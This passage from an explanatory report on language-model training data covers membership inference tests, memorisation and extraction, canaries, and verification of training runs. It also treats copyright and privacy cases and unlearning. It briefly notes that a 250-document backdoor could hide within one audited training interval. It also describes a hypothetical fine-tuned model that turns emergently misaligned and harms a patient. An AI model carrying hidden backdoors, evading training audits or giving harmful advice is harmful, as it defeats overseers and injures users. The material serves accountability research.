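*From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues, 2026) reports the cleanest measurement, with L₀ observed directly. The researchers used OLMo 2 1B, a small model whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, has published the training data and the order in which it was used. They matched 7,814 pairs of documents by source, length and difficulty, and chose one document from each pair at random. They then repeated the model's 50-billion-token midtraining, replacing some of the original text with the chosen documents. They measured L₀ on the institute's own model, which had trained on the same data except for the swaps.

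Among documents new to the model, the chosen document gained more than its partner in 85% of pairs. But the average difference was only 0.022 per token, and individual documents varied widely around it. The researchers set the threshold so that 1% of documents outside the training data would test positive (the false-positive rate). At that threshold, the test caught 3.8% of the documents in the training data (the true-positive rate).

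Suppose the newspaper runs this test on its flood article and gets a positive result. How much that means depends on the base rate *b*, the share of similar documents that the developer used:

P(used | positive) = 0.038b / (0.038b + 0.01(1 − b))

For 100,000 documents, the results would be:

| Base rate | Used documents that test positive | Unused documents that test positive | Chance that a positive is right |
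|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 8 | 998 | 0.8% |
| 5% | 190 | 950 | 17% |
| 50% | 1,900 | 500 | 79% |

A positive result multiplies the odds by 3.8, whatever they were before. The test would be of some use if the newspaper already had good reason to think the developer had used half of its archive, but without other evidence, a positive result would most likely be false. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that, with realistic base rates and models that were not overfitted, precision fell similarly for the attack that Hayes and colleagues used.

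Some documents are easier to identify than others. With a separate threshold for each source, Banaei and colleagues identified 52% of short posts from the question-and-answer site StackExchange, about 41% of scientific papers that the model had seen four times, and 79% of those it had seen eight times. The figures for papers rest on only about 100 pairs each. A much-reprinted article is therefore easier to detect than one that appeared once. Post-training does little to hide a developer's training data, since 89% of the average effect remained afterward.

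Combining results from several documents also strengthens the evidence. The test needed 13 matched pairs for an 80% chance of detecting that the model had trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. It needed 87 when L₀ came from an earlier public version of the model. The test could therefore be useful to a newspaper with thousands of articles, but the comparison documents have to match. Training on some scientific papers had made the model better at all scientific papers, and this general gain was nearly twice the effect of training on a particular paper. When the researchers compared 13 papers that the model had never seen with StackExchange posts, the test wrongly classed the papers as training data more than 99.9% of the time.

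### Can a false-positive rate be valid?

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024), in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*, argue that there is a more basic problem than weak tests. To persuade a judge, a publisher has to show that a positive result would be unlikely if the developer had not used the article. This depends on how models trained without the article behave. Only the developer could train such models, and doing so would be prohibitively expensive, so the publisher has to estimate the false-positive rate another way. Zhang and colleagues consider three alternatives and reject them all.

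The most common comparison set is articles published after the developer stopped collecting data. These are certainly not in the corpus, but they mention newer events and may be harder for a model to predict for that reason alone. Shi and colleagues found that deliberately mismatching the two groups changed AUC by as much as 0.42. Using articles from just before and just after the cut-off date reduces the mismatch. However, this doesn't test older articles, and the developer may have crawled the newspaper long before the official date.

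The third substitute is unpublished drafts. Drafts differ from finished articles in quality, and publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Zhang and colleagues imagine that J.K. Rowling had picked Harry Potter's name at random and could just as easily have called him Leo Osborne. A developer who removed the novels from its corpus would still train on reviews, encyclopedia entries and fan sites about Harry Potter. Its model would assign the published text a higher probability than the Leo Osborne version, and the test would give a false positive. For the same reason, a chatbot's ability to summarise a book is weak evidence that the developer trained it on the book.

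Two groups have tried to make the approach more reliable. In *Provable Training Data Identification for Large Language Models*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) control the share of errors in a list of items flagged as training data, rather than judging each item on its own. Their method compares each disputed item's score with the scores of items known to be outside the training data, and converts its rank into a p-value. A standard statistical procedure then determines how many items to flag. With a target of 5%, the share of errors in one experiment was 4.94%, compared with 13.11% for an earlier method.

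The guarantee holds only if the documents known to be outside the training data come from the same distribution as the disputed documents that the developer did not use. That experiment met this condition because the benchmark, WikiMIA, supplied both. But WikiMIA takes its training documents from before 2017 and its non-training documents from after 2023. A newspaper that calibrated the method on recent articles and then applied it to an old archive would break the condition and lose the guarantee.

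Zhao, Maini and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking Post-hoc Dataset Inference with Synthetic Data*, show how easily the condition fails. They shuffled one blogger's posts, divided them at random, and fine-tuned a model on one part. When they compared two parts that the model had not trained on, a standard test for whether a model trained on a collection gave a false positive every time, because individual posts differed in topic and vocabulary. They propose training a text generator on the disputed collection and using its output for comparison. They then train one classifier to distinguish real from generated text by the wording alone, and another that also uses the suspect model's scores. They infer that the model trained on the collection only if the second classifier does better.

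This reduces false accusations caused by style. It may not solve the Harry Potter problem, because a model that had learned the story from fan sites might also score the real text differently from an imitation. On the whole, Zhang and colleagues' objection still applies to ordinary published text and closed models. Banaei and colleagues avoided it by randomly choosing which documents the model would see, which an outsider usually cannot do.

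### Getting the text back out

A publisher has much stronger evidence if the model reproduces a long, distinctive passage of its text. The chance of this happening by accident is negligible, provided the prompt does not contain the passage.

Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025), in *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, measured this for 200 books and 14 models. They worked through each book in overlapping windows of 100 tokens. For each window they gave the model the first 50 tokens and calculated the probability that it would continue with exactly the next 50. This is the product of 50 separate probabilities, so it is usually tiny. Even a model that gave every correct token a 90% chance would reproduce the whole passage with a probability of only

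0.9^50 ≈ 0.5%

The researchers counted a passage as extracted if the probability was at least 0.1%. By this measure, most of the models had not memorised most of the books, but Meta's Llama 3.1 70B had memorised a few almost completely, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel. Given only the opening words of the Harry Potter novel, it generated a nearly exact copy of the 304-page book, according to *Probabilistic "Copies" in Generative AI Models* (2026).

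Famous books are the easiest to extract from a model. Ma, Domingo and colleagues (2025), in *Memorization*, used a model from the Llama 3 70B family to reconstruct *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* from its first 500 tokens, and found that extraction rates rose with a book's popularity. They suggest that popular books appear more often in the training data. Extraction therefore works best for texts that many other sites have copied or quoted. It shows that the text was in the corpus, but not which copy the developer used. If a model recited the flood article, the developer could have taken it from the newspaper, a site that reprinted it or a licensed archive.

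The choice of measure also affects how much a model seems to have memorised. *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright* (2026) examines a metric called book memorization coverage, which other researchers had used to support claims of near-total memorisation. The metric counts a word as covered if it appears in a matching passage in any of the model's outputs. A book could therefore score highly because many attempts each recovered a different fragment, even if no single attempt came close to reproducing the whole book.

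A failed extraction is no evidence that a developer left a text out of the training data. Hayes and colleagues took the 1,000 documents that their membership test ranked highest, of which 713 had been used in training. They could not extract any of the 713 with a meaningful probability. For the easiest one, an attacker would have needed about 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of success.

Commercial chatbots are also harder to check because their developers try to stop them reciting text. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) reports attempts to extract 14 books from four commercial models. With GPT-4.1, the amount recovered changed considerably with the prompting strategy. Starting again at each chapter revealed passages that a single run from the opening had missed, so recovering little text may only mean that nobody has found the right prompt.

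### Canaries

Publishers can avoid the false-positive problem by hiding a canary in their pages in advance. A canary is a random string, placed for example in HTML that browsers do not display. Benchmark creators use canary strings for a different purpose, to ask developers to leave the benchmark files out of training data.

Suppose the newspaper generates 1,000 random codes, deposits the list with a notary, draws one code by lot and hides it in its articles. A year later it measures a new model's loss on all 1,000 codes and ranks them. If the developer never used the pages, the model has no connection with the draw, and the published code is equally likely to land anywhere in the ranking. The probability that it comes among the lowest *k* losses out of *N* codes is therefore at most

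k / N

so a place in the lowest ten has a false-positive rate of at most 1%. Zhang and colleagues, who set out this argument, point out that nobody needs to retrain the model or know what else was in the corpus. The newspaper must choose the code at random, and the code must be meaningless, so that it does not influence what other people write.

The test is valid, but it can easily fail to detect that a page was used in training. A program that extracts the visible text from a page may drop a hidden code, and a developer who recognises the trick can filter it out. A model that sees the code only once also retains only a faint trace of it, as Banaei and colleagues found with whole documents. Repeating the code on thousands of pages would strengthen the trace but also make the code easier to spot. Canaries can't be used to test for articles that crawlers copied before the code was added.

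Watermarks apply the same principle to wording. A secret random key divides the vocabulary into two lists, and software rewrites the text to favour words from one of them. A model trained on enough of this text will show the same preference, and the publisher can calculate how unlikely that preference would be by chance. Zhang and colleagues cite work in which researchers detected a watermark when watermarked text made up 5% of the training data. One newspaper's text could make up that share of a small fine-tuning set, but not of a corpus of trillions of tokens.

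*Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) describes a more recent scheme that plants several kinds of canaries, including phrases and code patterns. The scheme achieved an AUC of 0.89 in 36,000 simulated trials but has not yet been tested on real language models.

### Searching an open corpus

If the developer publishes the corpus, an outsider can search it directly instead of inferring its contents from the model. Infini-gram, a search tool for very large text collections, builds a sorted index of every position in the text so that it can quickly find any exact sequence of words. Shi and colleagues used it to check that their comparison documents were absent from OLMo 2's training data. OLMoTrace, which the Allen Institute for AI released in 2025, uses the same technology to highlight passages in a model's answer that also occur word for word in the training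 data, and links to the documents that contain them.

The newspaper could paste in a sentence from the flood article and get an answer within seconds. An exact search will miss a translation or a paraphrase, and a match does not prove that the model learned the sentence from that document. But a search is far better than any statistical test for checking whether a text is in the corpus. A company that wanted to keep its data private could offer the search without releasing the corpus, which Shen and colleagues call membership access. Users would then have to trust that the company had indexed everything it trained on.

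### Proof of training data

That trust is the subject of *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, in which Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) ask how a developer could prove that a particular dataset produced a particular model. Their protocol works roughly as follows:

1. The developer records the data in the order that training will use them, together with the code, the settings and the random seed. It also saves checkpoints, which are copies of the model's parameters at regular intervals.
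2. It commits to these records by handing over cryptographic hashes, so that it cannot alter the files later without detection.
3. A verifier gets access to the records and picks some of the intervals between checkpoints.
4. For each of these, the verifier starts from the earlier checkpoint, trains on the declared data and compares the result with the later checkpoint. Small differences are acceptable, because the same calculation can give slightly different results on different chips.

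Retraining everything would take as much computation as the original training, so the verifier retrains only a sample of the intervals. Retraining five of 100 intervals takes about 5% of the original computation. A developer who used undeclared data in 20 of the intervals would then have a 68% chance of being caught, and one who used it in a single interval would have a 5% chance.

Choi and colleagues add a check that needs less computation to cover the rest. A model fits data it has just been trained on unusually well, then gradually loses this advantage. If the developer used a batch of documents at the declared point, the loss on them should dip at the next checkpoint. Banaei and colleagues found that a document's effect appeared at the first checkpoint after the model was trained on it, and that only 39% of the peak effect remained after another 4,000 to 6,000 steps. The check can expose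 a developer who declares data it did not use, but it is much less suited to finding undeclared training data, since the verifier does not know which documents to look for.

This gap is serious because the 250 documents that Souly and colleagues needed for a backdoor would fit easily into one interval, and their effect on the parameters might be hard to distinguish from hardware noise. The protocol also requires the developer to show its data and checkpoints to a verifier, and to have kept the necessary records from the start. It cannot establish whether the developer had any right to the data.

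Cryptographers are working on the confidentiality problem. A zero-knowledge proof lets one party convince another that a calculation was correct without revealing the inputs. Abbaszadeh and colleagues (2024) built a system of this kind, called Kaizen, for training neural networks. A verifier could check the proof in about a tenth of a second, but for an image model with 10 million parameters the developer needed about 15 minutes to produce the proof for each training step. OLMo 2 1B has about 100 times as many parameters, and its midtraining alone took 23,852 steps. Even at Kaizen's speed for the small model, proving those steps would take

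23,852 × 15 minutes ≈ 248 days

This method is therefore far from producing proofs for a leading commercial model. Partial retraining is feasible now if the developer agrees or a regulator can require it.

### Inspection by courts, regulators and evaluators

A court can make a company open its training data to inspection. In US lawsuits, each side must hand over relevant evidence before trial, and judges can settle disputes about what this includes. In the case brought by the New York Times and other newspapers, OpenAI let the newspapers' lawyers and experts search its training data on two isolated virtual machines. The lawyers told the court in November 2024 that they had spent more than 150 hours searching when OpenAI's engineers accidentally erased their work on one machine. OpenAI recovered much of the work but not the original folder structure and file names, so the lawyers could not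 use it to show where the company had used the newspapers' articles.

This kind of inspection can directly prove that a company used a particular work, even if the work left no detectable trace in the model. But it is slow and expensive, and only people with a plausible lawsuit can use it. Courts usually keep the details confidential, so another newspaper in the same position may learn nothing from the search.

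In the EU, the AI Office can demand information from developers without a lawsuit. Article 91 of the AI Act lets it demand the confidential technical file and any further information it needs to judge whether they are complying, which could include samples of the training data. Article 92 lets the office evaluate a model itself, or appoint independent experts to do so, when the documents are not enough or when it is investigating systemic risks. It can then demand access to the model through its programming interface or by other technical means, including the source code.

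Article 92 does not mention training datasets, so a developer might argue that it covers access to a model but not to the data used to train it. The office probably has a stronger claim to the data under Article 91, which lets it request information. The office sent its first requests only in August 2026, and it has no duty to find out whether a developer used a particular newspaper's articles.

Outside evaluators have recently gained another kind of access. In October 2026, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six people from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, had access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI announced in *Our first phase of embedded assessments* that it had made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These assessors also publish independently,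 but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

Neither arrangement gives the evaluators a legal right to inspect training data. Access like an employee's could include datasets and training logs, but many employees of a large company cannot see all of these. At OpenAI, each assessor can examine the data only if its agreed scope allows it. If the companies did include training data, embedded evaluators could check how closely the training examples resembled the safety tests that the company cites, which no test of a finished model can establish reliably. They could compare the two sets of files directly and publish the degree of overlap without releasing either.

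## Who answers for unlawful or defective data, and with what remedies?

Proving through an inspection that a developer used the newspaper's flood article does not by itself entitle the newspaper to a remedy. The training may have been lawful, or a contract may have shifted the cost to another company. If the newspaper wins, the court still has to decide what to do about the existing model.

### What each party owes

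EU law has the most detailed rules on how responsibility is divided along the supply chain. The table lists its main duties alongside the promises companies usually make in contracts. The duties for high-risk systems will not apply before December 2027.

| Party | Main duties under EU law | Usual promises by contract |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher, such as the newspaper | None to developers, but it must state any refusal of data mining in a suitable form | If it sells a licence, that it owns the rights |
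| Crawler or archive | Must respect copyright and privacy law in its own copying | Usually none |
| Data vendor | The same, plus a written agreement on the information and help it gives the developer of a high-risk system | That it collected the data lawfully, often with a cap on what it will pay |
| Developer of a general-purpose model | A copyright policy, the public summary, and documentation for companies that build on the model | To cover business customers against some copyright claims |
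| Fine-tuner | The developer's duties for its own changes, as a rule of thumb if it used more than a third of the original training computation | To follow the developer's terms of use |
| Deployer of a high-risk system | To follow the instructions, and check that any input data it controls is relevant and representative | The same |

A hospital that fine-tunes a model on its discharge letters will use far less than a third of the computation used to train the original model, so it does not take on the developer's duties for general-purpose models.

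Contracts fill some of the gaps. A warranty is a promise that a statement is true, for example that a vendor had permission to copy the texts it sells. An indemnity is a promise to pay the other party's losses if someone sues. Suppose a vendor sells a developer 1,000 scanned textbooks for $200,000, warrants that it had permission to copy them, and caps its indemnity at that price. The scans turn out to be pirated, and the developer settles with the publishers for $3,000 a book, or $3 million in total. The developer recovers $200,000 from the vendor and pays the other $2.8 million itself. If the vendor has gone out of business, the developer recovers nothing. The publishers never signed the contract, so the vendor's warranty does not stop them from suing the developer.

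In 2023, Microsoft, Google and OpenAI began offering to indemnify business customers against claims that a model infringes someone's intellectual property, usually on condition that the customer has not switched off the safeguards or tried to infringe. The indemnities don't cover bad advice, so a bank that deploys a chatbot may be protected if a novelist sues over the use of a book as training data, but not if a customer sues because the chatbot misled them.

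Outsiders rarely see these contracts and cannot work out their terms from a finished model. Shen and colleagues point out that nobody can tell by querying a model whether people consented to the use of their data, or whether a company paid its labelling workers what it said it did. They expect that workers, vendors or consumers who know such statements are false may have to push for them to be checked.

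### Who is responsible inside a developer?

Developers of general-purpose models can use the EU's voluntary Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. Commitment 8 of the code requires companies to allocate four responsibilities within the company for systemic risks, which are the large-scale risks of the most capable models, such as help with biological weapons. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) interprets this commitment.

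Suppose a team wants to add a set of synthetic documents near the end of training, and that the change could affect such a risk. The four responsibilities might work like this:

- *Risk ownership*: the head of the training team manages the risk and answers for it if the change goes wrong.
- *Support and monitoring*: a risk officer outside the team helps to assess the change and watches its effects.
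- *Assurance*: internal auditors, or outside ones, check that the assessment took place and was adequate.
- *Oversight*: a committee of the board supervises the whole process.

The company must also give these people enough money, staff, information and computing power. The risk officer may need the computing power to train a second model without the documents, to see how those documents affected the first.

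The Code allocates responsibility by risk, though, and a company can comply without naming anyone who answers for the corpus as a whole. Its copyright chapter asks companies to assign responsibility only for their copyright policy. Published safety frameworks tend to specify who approves a model's release, but rarely who approves a data mixture. The practitioners whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed described the same gap in other industries. On this evidence, several people probably make the data decisions at most developers, without anyone being named as responsible for them.

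### Consent and opt-out signals

Websites still refuse crawling mainly through robots.txt, a file in which a site can name a crawler, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, and disallow every page.

The signal has serious limits. A site has to name each crawler, so it cannot refuse one it has never heard of without refusing all of them, including search engines. The file applies only to the site's own addresses, so if another site reprints the flood article, the newspaper's refusal does not cover the copy. It also covers only whether a crawler may visit, although some companies have added a way for sites to refuse particular uses. Google, for example, lets sites refuse the use of their pages for training its Gemini models while staying in its search results. Finally, robots.txt cannot physically stop a crawler, and the technical standard says that the rules are not a form of access control.

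The Data Provenance Initiative measured how many sites were using such signals in *Consent in Crisis* (2024). It examined the robots.txt files and terms of service of about 14,000 web domains that feed three popular training corpora. In the year to April 2024, sites used robots.txt to close off about 5% of all tokens in C4, Google's corpus, and at least 28% of those from its most actively maintained and important sources. Sites that supply 45% of C4 also restricted crawling in their terms of service.

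The difference between 5% and 28% suggests that a developer who respects refusals loses little text overall but much of the best text. A separate problem is that a site's terms of service may forbid what its robots.txt file allows, and a simple crawler reads only the robots.txt file.

In the EU, a copyright owner's refusal has legal force. A 2019 directive allows anyone to copy lawfully accessible works for text and data mining (automated analysis to find patterns) unless the owner has appropriately reserved that right, for example by machine-readable means for online content. Developers that follow the copyright chapter of the Code of Practice commit to obeying robots.txt. In the United States, robots.txt has less legal force. In December 2025, a federal judge in New York rejected the publisher Ziff Davis's claim that OpenAI had circumvented a technical barrier by ignoring it.

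By 2026, the argument in Europe was mostly about how to make opt-outs clearer. *The Battle for Data* (Biga, 2026), a policy brief funded by Meta, defends the opt-out as a compromise between requiring a licence for every work and giving owners no say. Biga argues that it needs standard, machine-readable reservations and clear criteria for when one is valid. He rejects the word "balance" because every rule that makes data easier to get leaves owners with less. In his view, owners are still protected under any rule, since copyright applies to what a model produces. That protection does little for the newspaper if a model learned from its article but never reproduces it.

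An opt-out also treats silence as consent. A local historian who has never heard of GPTBot has not agreed to anything. Neither has a resident named in the flood article, who cannot opt out because the newspaper controls the site's robots.txt file. A refusal made after the crawl does not remove earlier copies unless the developer chooses to apply it retroactively, as Apertus's developers did.

### Pirated books

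The largest payment so far came from *Bartz v. Anthropic*, in which three authors sued Anthropic in 2024 for copying their books. Judge William Alsup ruled in June 2025 that training on the books was fair use, the American doctrine that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted that Anthropic could buy printed books and scan them. But the company had downloaded millions of books from pirate websites, and he ruled that building a library from those was not fair use.

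That left Anthropic facing a trial over the downloads. US law allows between $750 and $150,000 for each work that a defendant infringes, with the top of the range reserved for wilful infringement. For the 482,000 books in the case, that gives

482,000 × $750 ≈ $362 million

at the least and about $72 billion at the most. Anthropic settled for $1.5 billion. A judge gave final approval on 20 July 2026, according to the Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026), and authors and publishers had by then claimed about 91% of the books. The payment is about $3,000 per book.

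Anthropic must also destroy the pirated files (Twin Cities News Talk, *Court Approves Record $1.5B Copyright Settlement*, 2026), but it keeps its models. The settlement therefore penalizes the company for how it got the books but doesn't remove what its models learned from them. It is a strong deterrent to piracy, because buying the same books at $20 a copy would have cost about $10 million, less than a hundredth of the settlement. It offers nothing beyond the money to an author who objects to training itself, because a developer can now buy one copy of a book and train on it.

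American courts may disagree about whether training on copyrighted material is infringement. In September 2026, a federal appeals court upheld a ruling that Ross Intelligence, a legal research company, had infringed copyright by training its service on its competitor Westlaw's material, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Sides With Thomson Reuters In Battle Over AI Training* (2026). The court stressed that this was not a generative AI case. However, Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* reports that copyright lawyers expect others to test the court's reasoning in pending AI lawsuits almost immediately.

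Training on fine-tuning datasets may carry more copyright risk than training on books. Longpre and colleagues argue that fair use is unlikely to cover datasets written solely to train models, because a developer who trains on them is using them for their original purpose. Developers may also be the only market for a set of 10,000 expert answers, whereas a novel is sold to readers.

Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, an adviser to the EU's highest court, has drawn a line much like Alsup's. Like Company, a Hungarian publisher, sued Google over the use of its news articles in the Gemini chatbot. In his opinion of 3 November 2026, Szpunar took the view that the text-and-data-mining exception generally permits training (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Conclusiones del Abogado General ante el Tribunal de Justicia*, 2026). He limits this to lawful access, so a developer may not collect works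 from obviously illegal sources such as pirate sites (Cornelißen, *EuGH-Gutachten*, 2026). The opinion does not bind the court, which has yet to rule.

Szpunar gave these views on training only for completeness. He advised the court to reject the questions about training as hypothetical, partly because nothing showed that Google had trained on Like Company's articles. So a publisher that cannot prove that its work was used may never get a court to consider whether the use was lawful.

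Szpunar was more receptive to the complaint about Gemini's answers. Gemini can fetch a news article while it answers a question, and he thinks this can infringe the publisher's rights if the answer reuses the article's wording so recognisably that the user no longer needs to read the original. Anyone may repeat bare facts. He would hold the chatbot's provider responsible, rather than the user who typed the question, if such copying is inherent in the provider's business model or if the provider has not taken credible and effective steps against it.

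### Does a model contain the works it learned from?

If a model contains copies of protected works, every company that stores or distributes it may be infringing copyright, regardless of how its developer obtained the data. European courts disagree about whether models contain such copies.

GEMA, which collects royalties for songwriters in Germany, sued OpenAI over song lyrics. In November 2025, a Munich court held that OpenAI's models had memorised the lyrics and that storing them in the model was itself a reproduction, as Osborne Clarke's *GEMA vs. OpenAI* (2025) reports. The court also held that reciting the lyrics in response to simple prompts was a further infringement. It ordered OpenAI to stop and to disclose information about its use of the lyrics, and left the amount of damages to be decided later, according to TechnoLlama's *Victory for GEMA in Germany against OpenAI*.

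The ruling is narrower than some reports suggested. According to Open Future's *GEMA v OpenAI* (2025), it confirms that the data-mining exception covers training as long as the model does not memorise the works. Wolters Kluwer's *Copyright in Formaldehyde* argues that the court misunderstood machine learning and should not have treated memorisation as reproduction.

A week before the Munich ruling, the High Court in London reached the opposite conclusion in the picture agency Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion. Getty had dropped its main claim about training because it could not show that the training took place in Britain. It argued instead that distributing the model there amounted to importing an infringing copy. The court disagreed because the model did not store the images, as Osler's *German and UK courts diverge on whether AI models infringe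 copyright* explains. Getty's appeal was due before the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty’s appeal won’t address all UK AI copyright questions*.

The Munich court has since gone further in a case between GEMA and Suno, an American company whose software generates songs. It prohibited four acts involving six compositions: copying for training in the United States, memorisation in the model, offering the model to the public, and reproducing the music in its output, according to Conventus Law. The court applied US law to the American training and rejected fair use. It found that Suno had bypassed download restrictions to take the songs from YouTube, as The Freelance's *German court finds ‘AI’ outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports. The court also compared the model to an MP3 file, which discards some of the original sound but still counts as a copy.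 Suno must pay damages, according to Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026).

The MP3 comparison fits some texts better than others. When a model can continue most of a novel word for word, its parameters hold the novel in some usable form. But Cooper and colleagues found no sign of this for most of the books they studied, and the average document in Banaei and colleagues' experiment changed the model's loss too little for anyone to rebuild a paragraph from that change. A court that asked whether a model contains a particular work could therefore reach different answers for different works, even with the same model. The Munich and London rulings conflict partly because each court gave a general answer based on a few examples.

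What a developer must do to comply depends on whether the offence is the output or a copy in the model's parameters. A filter that blocks lyrics before they reach the user is cheap to add and may be enough if the offence is the output, but it does not remove a copy from the parameters.

### Personal data

Data-protection law applies to a model only if the model contains personal data. Hamburg's data-protection authority argued in July 2024 that large language models store only fragments of language, not personal data. That December, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, rejected this as a general rule in its Opinion 28/2024. Under the opinion, regulators must judge case by case whether a model is anonymous. It qualifies only if the chance of extracting people's data from it, or obtaining that data through ordinary questions, is insignificant.

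The opinion then considers three situations in which a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully:

1. The model still contains personal data, and the same company uses it. Whether the original breach makes the later use unlawful depends on the circumstances.
2. The model still contains personal data, and another company deploys it. The deployer should make an appropriate check of whether the developer broke the law.
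3. The developer made the model properly anonymous before anyone deployed it. The original breach does not make the later use unlawful.

The third situation gives developers a good reason to prevent memorisation. It also lets a company break the law to build a model and then run the model freely, although a regulator can still fine the company for the training. The second situation gives deployers a duty that many would struggle to perform, since the public summaries contain so little information about personal data.

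Regulators can impose fines, restrict the use of data or order a company to erase the data it processed unlawfully. If that is impossible, the board says regulators can order the company to delete the whole dataset or the model.

Regulators have been cautious in practice. In December 2024, Italy's regulator imposed the best-known European penalty for training on personal data, fining OpenAI €15 million partly because it had trained ChatGPT on such data without first identifying a legal basis. The regulator also ordered a public information campaign but took no action against the model. The Court of Rome annulled the decision in March 2026.

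### Orders to delete a model

In 2019 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer-protection law, ordered the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica to delete the data it had harvested from Facebook users and any algorithms derived from that data. European regulators can also order such deletion but rarely do.

In 2021, the US Federal Trade Commission settled a case against Everalbum, which ran a photo-storage app. The company had told users that it would apply face recognition only if they switched it on, but for most users it was on by default. Everalbum had also used some of their photos to develop face-recognition software for sale to businesses, and had kept the photos of people who closed their accounts. The settlement required it to delete the photos from closed accounts and the models it had developed with users' photos.

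Similar orders followed. In 2022, the company formerly called Weight Watchers had to delete models built on data its diet app had collected from children without parental permission. In 2023, the doorbell company Ring had to delete models derived from customers' videos that its staff had reviewed unlawfully.

Deletion suits the FTC because the agency usually can't fine a company for a first deception. If Everalbum had deleted only the photos, it would have kept everything it gained by misleading people. The FTC also doesn't have to establish what a model contains, since the remedy applies to anything the company derived from the data.

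Model deletion can be a disproportionate remedy, and the past orders are weak evidence of what a court would impose on a company that fought back. Cambridge Analytica was bankrupt and did not contest its case, the other companies agreed to settle, and none of the orders concerned a leading language model. In 2023, the New York Times asked a court to order the destruction of OpenAI's models that incorporate its work. A judge might hesitate to do so when the articles make up a tiny part of the corpus and the system cost hundreds of millions of dollars and serves millions of people. An order would also come too late for an open-weight model, because its users have their own copies, and it might miss later models trained on the deleted model's output.

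The cases compare as follows:

| Case | Complaint | Money | What happened to the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bartz v. Anthropic | Pirated books | $1.5 billion | Anthropic kept it and must destroy the pirated files |
| GEMA v. OpenAI | Memorised lyrics | Damages still to be set | OpenAI must stop reproducing the lyrics |
| GEMA v. Suno | Copied songs | Damages | Suno must stop reproducing the songs |
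| Getty v. Stability AI | Distribution of a model trained on its photos | None for copyright | Stability AI kept it |
| Italy and OpenAI | Personal data without a legal basis | €15 million, annulled | OpenAI kept it |
| FTC and Everalbum | Misleading users about their photos | None | Everalbum had to delete it |

### Why removing data from a trained model is hard

It would be fairer to remove the unlawful data's influence and keep the rest of the model. The only certain method is exact retraining, in which the developer deletes the documents from the corpus and repeats the training. For a large model, this can cost as much as the original run.

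Saved checkpoints help less than one might expect. Suppose a developer has to remove 250 documents scattered at random through a training run. It can restart from the last checkpoint before the first of them. With *n* documents, the first turns up on average after a fraction

1 / (n + 1) = 1 / 251 ≈ 0.4%

of the run, so the developer has to repeat more than 99% of it. If its records show that all 250 entered in a final stage that took 2% of the computation, it has to repeat only that stage. Good lineage records can therefore make an expensive remedy affordable.

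*Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule et al., 2021) proposes another approach, which is to split the data into separate parts, train a model on each and combine the models' answers. To remove one document from a system with 20 parts, the developer retrains only one small model. But removing 250 scattered documents would almost certainly require retraining all 20, and large language models lose much of their ability if each is trained on only a twentieth of the data.

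Approximate unlearning changes the finished model directly. In the simplest version, the developer continues training but adjusts the parameters to raise the loss on the unwanted documents while keeping it low on other text. This takes a tiny fraction of the original computation. Ideally, the result behaves like a model that was never trained on the documents. Raising the loss too far damages the model's knowledge of related topics and makes it unusually bad at predicting the documents, which reveals that they were once in the training data.

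Tests of unlearning methods have mostly been discouraging. *MUSE* (2024) applied eight methods to models that had learned Harry Potter books or news articles. Most reduced word-for-word recitation, but only one didn't leave strong evidence of what the developer had removed, and general ability suffered. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (2024) found that quantization can reverse unlearning. Quantization stores a model's parameters with fewer digits so that it runs on cheaper hardware. Models treated with methods designed to preserve general ability retained about 21% of the unwanted knowledge before quantization and 83% after quantization to four bits. The methods had hidden the knowledge with small adjustments to the parameters, and rounding erased those adjustments.

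Glarou and Jaggi found with medical text that a little fine-tuning can also undo unlearning. Longpre and colleagues add that companies have little incentive to use methods that can damage other parts of a product. They conclude that early choices about data have lasting consequences.

Whether unlearning is enough depends on what the remedy is for. It may satisfy a songwriter who wants a chatbot to stop reciting her lyrics. But a court that orders a company to erase a copy, or a regulator worried about someone with access to the parameters, should not rely on unlearning without tests that include quantization and further fine-tuning.

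### When lawful data makes a model harmful

Nearly all these remedies apply only if the developer lacked some right to the data, so they protect people such as novelists, songwriters and those who appear in photos. They don't help someone injured by a model if the developer had every right to the data that made it dangerous. Szpunar (2026) acknowledges in *Opinion of Advocate General Szpunar* that intellectual property law can address only "a small fraction" of AI's implications.

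Suppose the hospital fine-tunes a model on its own discharge letters, with every permission it needs. Some letters contain bad advice, and the model becomes careless in other conversations too, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. It tells a patient to stop taking a medicine, and she becomes seriously ill. She has no remedy under copyright or privacy law. She also has no contract with the developer, and the developer's indemnity covers the hospital only against intellectual property claims.

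The patient could sue the hospital for negligence, but she would have to show that it failed to take reasonable care and that this caused her illness. The hospital might reply that nobody could have foreseen such an effect from a few letters, but it could have tested the model afterwards. A claim against the developer would be harder, because she would need evidence about its pretraining data and the developer could blame the hospital's changes to the model.

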